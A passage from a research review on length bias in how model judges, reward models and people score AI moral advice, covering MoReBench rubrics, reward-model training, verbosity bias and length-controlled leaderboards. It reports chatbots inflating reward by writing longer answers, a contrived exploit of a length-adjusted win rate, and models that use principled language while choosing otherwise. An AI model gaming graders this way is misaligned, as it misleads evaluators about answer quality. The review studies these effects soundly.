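| Qwen3-30B | 3,691 | 70.3 | 19.0 | 5,973 | 75.4 | 12.6 |

In thinking traces, the smaller model scores higher in all five pairs before correction, and the larger one scores higher in four of them afterwards. Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models can work through some steps internally, while small models have to write them out, which gives the judge more to score. The Gemini models don't fit this explanation, because Flash outscored Pro with shorter traces. The comparison is also rough, because the traces of some commercial models, including GPT-5, are only summaries of their reasoning.

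The pattern is much weaker in final answers, which are closer to the advice that human raters see. The smaller model leads in three pairs before correction and in two after it. The paper's appendix says that the smallest Claude and Qwen3 models led on final answers, but its own figures show the larger ones ahead. The smaller model also did not always win by writing more, since gpt-oss-20b's final answers beat gpt-oss-120b's with about 1,100 fewer characters.

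Across the fourteen models tested, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.75 between the length of final answers and their uncorrected scores. This depends almost entirely on the two Claude models, which wrote the shortest answers and scored lowest. Without them, the correlation is about 0.12. Very short answers may miss criteria, but among models that wrote between 4,000 and 6,400 characters, those that wrote more did not score noticeably higher.

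The corrected scores, by contrast, mostly reflect length. Ranking the fourteen models by corrected score on final answers gives the same order as ranking them from shortest to longest, except that three neighbouring pairs are swapped. The uncorrected scores lie between 63 and 78, while the longest answers are three times as long as the shortest, so dividing by length affects the ranking more than differences in quality do.

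### Philosophers' reasoning at a fixed length

Chiu and colleagues also tested whether their rubric scores varied with quality when length barely changed. Six experts each wrote low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning for some of 30 scenarios, aiming for about 500 words per text. The instructions compared low quality to the work of an average middle-school pupil, medium to that of a college student and high to that of a trained philosopher. Scores differed significantly between the three levels. Since the texts were about equally long, the rubrics must measure something besides length.

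The rubrics may still mainly measure coverage. Experts were instructed to overlook many of the affected people in the low-quality version and to consider all of them in the high-quality one. A rubric that counts considerations would easily detect that difference. It might be worse at detecting good judgement about which considerations matter, as in the drunk driver's case, where a single fact should settle the question. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the rubrics have trouble separating medium-quality from high-quality reasoning.

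Five other experts wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of reasoning averaged 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference, so the rubrics did not seem to favour one side of a dilemma.

If these scores are on the same scale as the models' scores, the philosophers' best work earned a surprisingly low 53 to 55 out of 100, while every model's final answers earned more than 63. Length does not explain the gap well, because Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.4 with answers of about 2,000 characters, and 500 words usually take about 3,000. The comparison is loose, because the models answered 500 scenarios and the philosophers only 30. A philosopher who develops one argument carefully may meet fewer criteria than a model that lists many considerations in a sentence each. The judge is a language model, so it may also recognise points more easily when another model has written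 them.

### How wording changes a rubric score

A criterion can also be so demanding that good answers fail it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this happened often in MoReBench. (Lazar is also an author of *Discerning What Matters*, the study that found models struggling to identify relevant features in messy scenarios.)

Zhu and Lazar first had models write a rubric for each scenario, as the philosophers had done. In 100 scenarios, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84% to 89% of the content of the human rubrics. The same models' ordinary answers scored only 68% to 72%. The models can apparently identify considerations that they leave out of their answers. Zhu and Lazar do not count this against the models because, in their view, moral reasoning is about organising relevant considerations rather than listing as many as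 possible. A short answer can therefore lose marks for being selective.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable. For the rubrics, the judge only had to decide whether the same underlying moral point appeared, which is a looser test. Even LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% of the human content on this test, compared with 54% in its ordinary answers. A list of twenty or more separate points is also easy to match against another list.

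Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which a human-written criterion and a model-written one made the same or nearly the same point, and had a judge check the same answer against both. Answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4% of the time. The human criteria often added requirements, such as a word like "honestly", or required an answer both to mention a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion.

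MoReBench's experts were instructed to write criteria that most good responses would meet and that did not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. The revision changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of thirteen models from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers. That increase is about as large as the gap between thinking traces and final answers in the original benchmark, so a low rubric score can reflect strict wording as easily as missing text.

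It is less clear that the new wording measures moral reasoning better. Making a criterion more general almost guarantees that more answers will meet it. After the change, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Small models may reason nearly as well as large ones about these tidy scenarios, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or the easier criteria may no longer separate good answers from mediocre ones.

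General wording could also make a rubric more vulnerable to padding. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to explain that a hereditary illness would give the sister a medical reason to know. The padded answer clearly fails. If an editor generalises the criterion to "acknowledges that other family members are affected", a lenient judge might accept the padded answer's remark that there are strong feelings on every side. The broader wording would be fairer to good answers that take another approach, but it would also let an unhelpful remark earn credit.

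The human rubrics have gaps too. In 100 scenarios, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 cases of a point that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 of a point that appeared only in the human one. The models' totals combine eleven rubrics for each scenario, so they include many repeats. Nearly half of the model-only points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that philosophers may not regard all of these as moral considerations. But where the extra points are sound, a long answer gets no credit for them under the human rubric, so rubrics can under-reward elaboration as well as over-reward it.

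### Mature moral language and the chosen action

A model judge can also score the style of reasoning instead of its coverage. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked three model judges to place more than 600 responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment, through respect for rules and social order, to universal ethical principles. The responses came from thirteen models and covered six classic dilemmas, including whether Heinz should steal a drug that could save his dying wife.

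The judges placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of human adults in the reference figures that Kasat and colleagues used. Yet some models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, gave reasons typical of the top stages while making choices that the researchers considered typical of lower ones. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and suspect that training teaches models to sound morally mature without reasoning that way. For most models, though, the stated reasons and the choices broadly matched.

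The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice more than the choice itself. Someone could refuse to steal the drug because they fear prison or because they respect a principle about property, so assigning the refusal to a low stage requires an assumption that many philosophers would reject. Kasat and colleagues also did not check the judges' classifications against human ones, and they acknowledge that training may bias the judges toward principled language.

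Length seems to have had little effect on these classifications. Models trained for reasoning wrote 387 words on average and models trained for coding only 198, but the type of training had no significant overall effect on the stage. The strongest predictors of a high stage were semantic density, a measure of how much meaning the text packs in, and syntactic complexity. This kind of judge may reward dense, elaborate sentences more than additional ones. However, so many responses were already near the top of the scale that a modest effect of length would be hard to detect.

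An experiment by Chiu and colleagues suggests that written reasoning can affect what a model chooses. They replaced the thinking traces of three models with philosophers' arguments for the opposite action, and the models changed their choice 81% to 92% of the time. Arguments for the action a model had already chosen changed its choice at most 10% of the time. But the inserted arguments also ended in a clear recommendation, so the models may have followed the recommendation rather than the reasoning, much as people followed GPT-4o's advice about the laptop even when it came with padding instead of reasons.

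### Testing a judge with padded answers

On general tasks, model judges can favour longer answers even when those answers are no better. None of these three studies of moral reasoning had a judge score the same answer before and after padding. They compare different models, or traces with final answers, so the content always differs along with the length.

MoReBench would make such a test easy. Researchers could take one model's final answers to the 500 public scenarios and double their length by restating reasons and adding sympathetic phrases, as Goldberg and colleagues did with peer reviews. People would need to check that the additions contained no new considerations. If a criterion changed from "no" to "yes" more often when the judge read the longer answer than when it reread the original, that would be a sign of length bias. At the prices Chiu and colleagues paid in September 2025,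 running their judge on one set of 500 answers would cost about $3.

A second version could add true but irrelevant facts, such as where the sister lives, to test whether the judge gives credit for breadth that does not help the person asking. The version with restated reasons would test whether the judge counts repetition as new content. Running both versions with the original criteria and with Zhu and Lazar's more general ones would also show whether padding earns more credit under looser wording.

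## Whether length bias in general preference data carries over to ethical questions

Researchers have studied length bias far more thoroughly on general questions than on moral ones. They have traced it from people's choices between answers to reward models, and then to chatbots' own answers. Whether this bias carries over to moral advice depends partly on why raters and models favour longer answers.

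### From people's choices to longer answers

Developers often tune a chatbot in two stages. They first collect preference data, which record which of two answers people chose, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*. Its predicted chance that a person would prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that is one point ahead has a 73% chance. In the second stage, developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

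Length bias can enter when a reward model is trained on people's choices between answers. If people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a reward model that always picks the longer answer will predict 60% of the choices. When the chatbot is then trained to score well on that reward model, it can raise its score by writing more.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies this process in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions and uses upvotes in place of choices. In RLCD, a language model was prompted to write a better and a worse reply to each message.

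| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly any better after training, so nearly all of the improvement came from longer answers.

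A slight human preference for longer answers can become a strong one in a reward model. In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only a little more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most pairs, and that the pairs they learned most easily were those in which people had preferred the longer answer. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

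One WebGPT question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before the second stage of training, the model answered in one sentence that adults have developed the muscle memory to stay in place. Afterwards, it added that rolling might be uncomfortable, that people could hurt themselves, that some choose to lie still, and that certain medical conditions cause movement at night. Some of this is elaboration, but the new answer concludes that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort, which is a worse explanation than muscle memory.

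The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while a model trained with the real reward model won 58%. Language models judged these comparisons, so their own length bias may have contributed to the result. But that bias cannot fully explain it, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although those answers were even longer.

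Length bias was difficult to remove without losing accuracy. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers did not win more often. This eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, apparently because the model had learned mostly about length.

### Early tests of model judges

Model judges can have the same bias. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original, so that each point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two.

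GPT-4 did worse on a less obvious test. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had it compare answers to three writing tasks, including a travel blog post about Hawaii. It tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. This could have been good judgement, since a longer blog post may be better.

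Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human choices in a dataset of conversations that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. People also tended to prefer longer answers in this dataset. But GPT-4's choices matched theirs much more often when they had chosen the longer answer than the shorter one. GPT-4's choices therefore seemed not to reflect whatever had made people prefer some of the shorter answers.

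*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested arguments, which are closer in form to moral advice than lists or blog posts are. Models argued for competing answers in 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. The debaters' ratings rose with the word limit, and the judge favoured longer arguments even when their quality was lower.

### Reward models and judges since 2025

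In 2025, reward models still favoured longer answers, but people did not always prefer them. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to be longer without changing anything else. It then shortened the longer version, so that both texts in each pair were rewrites.

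Four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, compared with only 33.7% for human raters. The human figure comes from about a hundred pairs, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low, but even then most people would have preferred the shorter version.

This seems to conflict with the peer review trial by Goldberg and colleagues, in which padding raised scores. The format may explain the difference. Evaluators in that trial saw one review each, while these raters saw both answers side by side and had to explain their choice, so they could notice that the longer one added little. In ordinary preference data the two answers also differ in content, so people who choose the longer one may be choosing its additional content.

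The longer versions may also have been worse to read. The paper's example adds "muscular fortification" and a remark about cortisol to a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise. People might reject the longer version for its style, or for including details they didn't ask for. So the experiment is good evidence that reward models and people differ, but weaker evidence that people dislike length itself.

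Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on examples in which the longer answer lost. The retrained models chose the longer version less often, about 45% of the time, but their disagreement with people about individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance.

Model judges now seem to differ in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five on two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer contained filler; in the other, the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. With filler, the Gemini and Llama judges still favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o showed little preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. A judge can therefore reward completeness without rewarding filler, so a study that uses a model judge needs to test that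 particular model for length bias.

The effect of a judge's length bias also depends on whether one side consistently writes longer answers. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that when humans had rated two spoken answers as equally good, every model judge tested preferred the longer one. This hardly changed the ranking of the systems being compared, because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no system consistently gave the longer answers. When AI advice is compared with human advice, the AI's answers are usually longer, so a judge with the same bias would consistently favour the AI.

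### Why the bias could carry over

A general reward model uses the same network to score answers about the father's illness and answers about exercise. If that network has learned to score longer answers higher, there is no obvious reason this would change when the subject is ethics. A model judge is also the same model for every question, and human raters may bring the same habits to both subjects.

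Length bias could be even stronger for moral questions, because their answers are harder to check. A reward model that cannot learn what makes one moral answer better than another may rely more on length. Singhal and colleagues' results only partly support this. Length and reward correlated most strongly on WebGPT, where the reward model was least accurate, but the correlation was nearly as strong on RLCD, where the reward model was most accurate, at 80%.

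Ties are another reason to expect length bias to carry over to some extent. *AudioJudge* found the bias in pairs that people considered equally good, and many pairs of moral answers may also have no clear winner. If two answers both say to keep the father's secret for now and give a sensible reason, a small preference for length could decide between them.

Related biases could favour longer moral answers indirectly. Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers of similar length that made many vague ones. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of these pairs, typically because they chose the vague answer. A moral answer that mentions everyone's feelings, family traditions and the importance of trust, without saying how any of them bears on the decision, could benefit in the same way. However, the test questions were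 about research on language technology, and the raters were the researchers themselves.

### Why moral answers could be different

Someone who asks for moral advice may want a verdict. If they need to decide whether to tell their sister something when they see her tonight, a long discussion could feel like a refusal to answer. But someone who asks about exercise can stop reading after the first useful fact and lose little.

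Readers may also dislike being lectured. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to skip a colleague's leaving party might only want to know whether an apology would be enough. Three hundred words on loyalty and community could annoy them, even if all of it is relevant. Long moral advice can make readers feel judged in a way that equally long instructions for removing a wine stain would not.

Finally, raters may judge moral answers by whether they agree with them. Someone who thinks the sister has a right to know will probably reject an answer that says "I would not tell your sister yet", whether it is 25 words long or 100. Garcia and colleagues found that length did not predict agreement, which fits this argument.

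But raters can choose the answer they agree with only when the answers reach different verdicts. In preference data, both answers often come from the same model or similar ones, and they may well give the same advice. The rater then has to choose on some other basis, which could be length. The argument is therefore more reassuring about comparisons between opposing views than about the data developers use for training.

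These three arguments also mainly concern people. A reward model will learn that people dislike lectures only if its training data include enough cases where they rejected one. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favored longer answers that people had rejected, and the same could happen with ethical questions. Length bias is therefore more likely to carry over in reward models than in human raters, at least until someone trains or tests the models on moral advice.

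### The closest direct test

Singhal and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to train a reward model for harmlessness, which was meant to give less harmful replies higher scores. Here the correlation with length reversed to about −0.3, so longer replies tended to get lower scores. Training a chatbot with this reward model did not make its replies longer.

The harmlessness model predicted only 68% of unseen pairs correctly, so the choices were hard to predict, yet it did not learn to favour long replies. This is a counterexample to the idea that any hard-to-judge preference becomes a preference for length. Whether a reward model learns to favour length seems to depend heavily on what it is trained to value.

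The reason for the reversal, however, mostly doesn't apply to moral advice. Singhal and colleagues suggest that short replies score well because refusing to answer is often harmless. "I can't help with that" may be the best reply to a user who asks for help with a burglary, but it would be useless to someone wondering what to tell their sister. The result shows that length bias can reverse when the task involves values, but not that it reverses when people want advice.

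Saito and colleagues asked GPT-4 which assistant was more helpful in the helpful and harmless conversations. They reported one overall pattern without separating ethical conversations from requests for recipes or travel tips, so their analysis also leaves open whether length bias carries over to ethical questions.

A better test could use preference data that records the topic. PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people from many countries, distinguishes conversations about values and controversial subjects from conversations on any topic the participant chose. Researchers could estimate how much length adds to the same participants' ratings in each kind of conversation. They would also need to record each answer's verdict and whether the participant agreed with it. Otherwise, a weak effect of length could simply mean that participants had strong opinions about the verdicts.

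### Longer advice about self-discipline

Advice about personal problems is closer to moral advice than most of these general questions are. In the second study in *When AI Gives Advice*, GPT-5 revised 25 top-voted Reddit comments on posts about self-discipline, along with GPT-4o's replies to the same posts. It made two revisions of each, one on its own and one following feedback from people with jobs such as teaching and counselling. Forty-nine raters with similar jobs then compared the four versions.

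The original Reddit comments averaged 113 words. GPT-5's own revisions averaged 317, although its instructions were to make minimal edits and match the original length. The revisions that followed human feedback, under a stricter length limit, averaged 120.

Raters ranked the 317-word comments first when asked which advice was best overall, but third, behind both versions of GPT-4o's replies, when asked which would do the most good over the next few months. The 120-word comments came last both times. The texts were the same for both questions, so the benefit of the extra material depended on the question. Length may affect general impressions more than judgements about consequences, but this study can't establish that because the versions also differed in content.

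Much of the added text was elaboration. In one post, a 31-year-old man with no job and few friends, who keeps fit and wants to help people, asks how to fix his life. The original comment tells him in 22 words to become a fitness instructor. GPT-5's revision keeps that advice and suggests emailing a local gym, getting a first-aid certificate and coaching one friend for free. It also includes a minimum to do on bad days and a crisis line. A rater has good reasons to prefer this version, although someone already overwhelmed might find one suggestion easier to follow than six.

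Length may also have affected the first study, in which GPT-4o outscored GPT-5 on most measures. The researchers had set GPT-5 to low verbosity, which could have removed detail that raters liked.

These posts resemble moral dilemmas in that they have no answer key and the raters are judging a stranger's problem. But the man who wants to fix his life is asking what would be good for him, and nobody else has a competing claim, so extra practical steps are nearly always welcome. In the case of the father's secret, an extra step such as phoning the sister's doctor could wrong somebody.

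### Short replies to people's feelings

*EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024), a study of empathy, compares lengths more directly. Raters with a background in psychology or social work scored replies to people describing emotional experiences. A small language model, Zephyr-7B, generated one set of replies without length restrictions and another with instructions to be brief and a cap on its output. The unrestricted replies averaged 152 characters and the brief ones 75.

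The longer replies scored moderately higher on all four measures of empathy, by 0.45 standard deviations for how engaging the reply was, 0.42 for how well it suited the situation, 0.39 for understanding the person's emotions and 0.30 for naturalness. According to the paper, most of the differences it tested across all the models are no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Judging by the published significance levels, the difference in naturalness would no longer be significant, while the other three would remain so.

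Yet Sotolar and colleagues also report that length correlated with only some of the empathy ratings. If raters had simply rewarded longer replies, length should have correlated with all of them. The brief replies may have scored lower because the model left out something specific about the person's situation. Content also made some difference when replies were similar in length. A version of Zephyr trained to be more empathetic wrote replies of 63 characters, about as long as the human replies in the study, and raters found them somewhat more natural and engaging than the human ones.

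These replies are further from moral advice than the self-discipline comments are, because nobody was asking what to do. They are also so short that the 25-word answer about the father's secret, at 110 characters, falls between the study's brief and free replies. The results may offer some evidence on whether one sympathetic sentence is better than half of one, but they cannot show how raters respond when advice grows from 25 words to 100.

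### Different readers, different preferences

A weak average effect of length could also hide strong preferences in opposite directions. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, examined people's choices in three preference datasets. They kept only open-ended questions whose two answers were similar in meaning, then measured nine features of the answers' style.

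Length was not one of the nine, but "information richness" was, and longer answers will often be richer. Greater richness raised the odds that people would choose an answer by 89% in one dataset and 68% in another. In the third, MultiPref, it had no significant effect. The two datasets with an effect both came from Chatbot Arena, so they are not fully independent. The analysis did not adjust for length, so some of the apparent effect of richness could be an effect of length, or the reverse.

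In MultiPref, a more authoritative style lowered a response's odds of being chosen by about 11%. This partly supports the idea that readers dislike lectures. But a text can sound authoritative without moralising, as good assembly instructions do, and the questions were not selected for moral content.

In a second study, ten daily users of language models in the UK adjusted the style of GPT-4o mini's answers to three questions until they liked the result. More extraverted participants preferred less rich and less complex answers, while those who scored higher on openness preferred more complex and more authoritative ones. If readers of moral advice differ in the same way, a longer answer could please one group and irritate another while the average rating hardly changed. Ten people are too few to establish which personalities prefer which style, and Chevi and colleagues present the work as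 preliminary. A larger study could test for such differences in moral advice by giving each person short and long versions of answers to several dilemmas and checking whether their preference stays consistent.

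## What is lost and gained when length is held constant

Researchers can hold length constant by asking the AI for a set number of words, capping its answers, adjusting the results by regression, or editing one answer into longer and shorter versions. All four methods can change or discount the content of the advice along with its length.

### Word targets and caps

Asking for a set number of words assumes that the AI gives much the same advice at any length. Nair and Wang (*Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, 2025) tested a similar assumption on small open models from five families. The models answered everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. They first chose between two actions without giving arguments, and Nair and Wang inferred which values each model's choices favoured. The models then had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important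 values first.

The values at the top of these lists correlated only weakly with the values behind the choices. The order also depended on list length, since lists of five resembled the longer lists less than the longer lists resembled each other. So when Howe and colleagues told GPT-4 to write half as much, it may have changed its reasons as well as used fewer words. But Nair and Wang varied the number of arguments instead of the word count, and larger models may be more consistent. Some of the variation was random, because the order could change when a model answered the same prompt again.

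Matching the length of the AI's advice to a human's also assumes that the human chose that length. A newspaper columnist has limited space, and an editor may have cut the column to fit. If the editor removed repetition, raters are comparing the AI's first draft with an edited text. The columnist may also get a lower rating if the editor cut a good reason to save space.

A cap sets only a maximum, so the AI can still write more than the human, as GPT-4 did in Aharoni and colleagues' study. If researchers tell the model the limit, it can write a shorter answer to fit. If they instead cut answers off at 50 words, the elaborated answer about the father's illness would end mid-sentence, before it mentioned that the illness might be hereditary.

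Researchers can also leave the AI's answer unchanged and compare it with one of similar length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, did this by keeping reference answers in several length bands. In one example, about whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a long answer to a short reference, while human voters preferred the reference. When the reference was also long, GPT-4 and the humans agreed. This method assumes that the references are equally good at every length, which would be hard to arrange with published advice columns.

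### Adjusting by regression

Regression leaves the answers unchanged and adjusts the results. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the method for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The regression predicts that probability from three terms:

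P(model wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability.

- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- **Length:** d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. φ is the strength of the length effect for this pair of models. The tanh function levels off, so a gap of one standard deviation has 76% of the maximum effect and a gap of two has 96%.
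- **Instruction:** γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together, then fit the other terms for one model at a time. To predict the result at equal length, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average over the instructions:

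Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns 70% into 30%. Dividing a score by length does not preserve these properties.

Suppose that an AI's moral advice wins 70% of comparisons with a columnist's. The odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33, and their natural logarithm is 0.85. If length contributes 0.50 of this, 0.35 remains, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.35) is about 0.59. The adjusted win rate is therefore 59%, which attributes 11 points of the AI's 20-point lead over an even split to length. (For simplicity, this treats all the dilemmas alike. The full method makes a prediction for each one and then averages.)

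Adjusting for length makes it harder to raise a score by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its unadjusted win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. After adjustment, the rates were 51.6% for the detailed answers and 41.9% for the concise ones. The concise answers still lost more often than not, perhaps because they left out something useful.

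The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker support for the adjustment than it seems, because the voters may favour longer answers too, and an increase of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The adjustment can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only strong answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the adjusted rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%. Something similar could happen by accident with a columnist who answers some letters with a one-line joke. If readers dislike the jokes, the regression may attribute those losses to length and make the columnist's adjusted score too high.

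A regression can reliably estimate how raters would judge AI and human advice of equal length only if some of the pairs are similar in length. In Maier and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers, so a length-adjusted score would be mostly extrapolation.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) applied the same idea to human votes on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS runs. The Arena's ratings come from a regression that gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two models' strengths. Style control adds the answers' length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression. Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. Before a final rescaling, a 75-word gap therefore counts as 0.6 between answers of 25 and 100 words, but as about 0.07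 between answers of 525 and 600 words.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and lists had the next largest, at 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In more recent data from *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, but lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17). In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots. In a regression that also included formatting and language, a difference of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. The researchers warn that long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the effects of length and formatting.

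Length also had a much stronger association with ratings among short answers than among long ones. Below the median of 691 tokens, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds, compared with 6.3% above it. Much of the advice in the columnist studies was shorter than 691 tokens, so length could matter more there than it does on average.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the adjustment to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone makes sense if cheerfulness distracts voters from a wrong answer about physics. But someone with a sick father may reasonably want a sympathetic reply, and the AI would get no credit for writing one after the adjustment.

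Adjusted rankings are not clearly better measures of quality than unadjusted ones. The full adjustment for formatting, length and language moved 36 of Compar:IA's 116 models by at least ten places. But Zilinskas and colleagues found that the rankings' correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell from 0.72 before any adjustment to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The small drop for formatting could be chance. Moral advice has no comparable index, so researchers would find it even harder to tell whether an adjustment had improved the results.

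### How adjustment can remove real quality

A regression on length cannot show whether length is a confound or a mediator. Without a measure of the reasons a response gives, its length term combines any preference raters have for long text with any preference for the extra reasons in it.

In the worked example, the fair win rate is 59% if the 0.50 comes entirely from padding, still 70% if it comes entirely from good reasons, and about 64% if it comes equally from both. The votes are compatible with all three. Adjusting for length may therefore remove credit for real quality, but any advantage from padding remains without the adjustment.

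Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator and say that their method assumes the user wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. LMSYS warns that length may correlate with quality, and planned randomised trials for this reason. In *RSI Arena*, a model's median answer length correlated with its rating at 0.78 before style control and 0.72 after. The better models may also have written more, or the adjustment may have left some length bias.

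Hu and colleagues investigated why length affects a GPT-4 judge's choices. An answer repeated three times lost to the original more often than not, as did an answer filled with unrelated details or faulty logic. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The researchers conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information.

If that is right, much of what a length adjustment removes is elaboration. Hu and colleagues still recommend matching lengths to stop models from winning simply by writing more. This makes sense for a leaderboard, where developers have an incentive to inflate scores, but it is less suitable for finding out whose advice is better.

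If researchers added the number of relevant considerations to the regression, they would have trouble separating its effect from that of length, as they do with bold text, because longer answers usually contain more considerations. They would need long answers with few considerations or short answers with many, and ordinary advice may not include enough of either.

### Editing the same answer

Editing can create answers that differ only in length, and Goldberg and colleagues used this method when they padded peer reviews. But the editor must change nothing else, and language models often do. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, and it also corrected the spelling. In one case, the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, although the first letter should not have mattered.

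To measure the effect of length, the researchers have a model lengthen a short answer and then shorten the result. They compare these two rewrites with each other instead of comparing either one with the original. Because the model has tidied both texts, the effect of tidying should cancel out. Measured this way, length had a much smaller effect on several reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested.

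The method assumes that the accidental changes are the same in both directions. This is doubtful for moral advice, because a model may add a reason when it lengthens an answer and drop one when it shortens an answer. Rewriting twice would not cancel out these changes.

*DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, is designed to shorten only redundant text. It rejects an edit that keeps too little of the original wording and, for some kinds of question, one that changes the numbers. These checks could still pass an edit that removes a moral reason. Deleting the two sentences about hereditary illness from the elaborated answer would leave about 70% of its words and change no numbers. A person would need to compare the reasons in a moral answer before and after the edit.

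### An experiment that could separate length from reasons

A better experiment would vary length and considerations independently. For each dilemma, researchers would write five answers with the same verdict and a similar tone. For the father's illness, the short, padded and elaborated answers already provide three. The fourth is short but covers several considerations:

> Not yet. It's your father's news. But ask him to tell her, because she'd want time with him and may need testing if it's hereditary.

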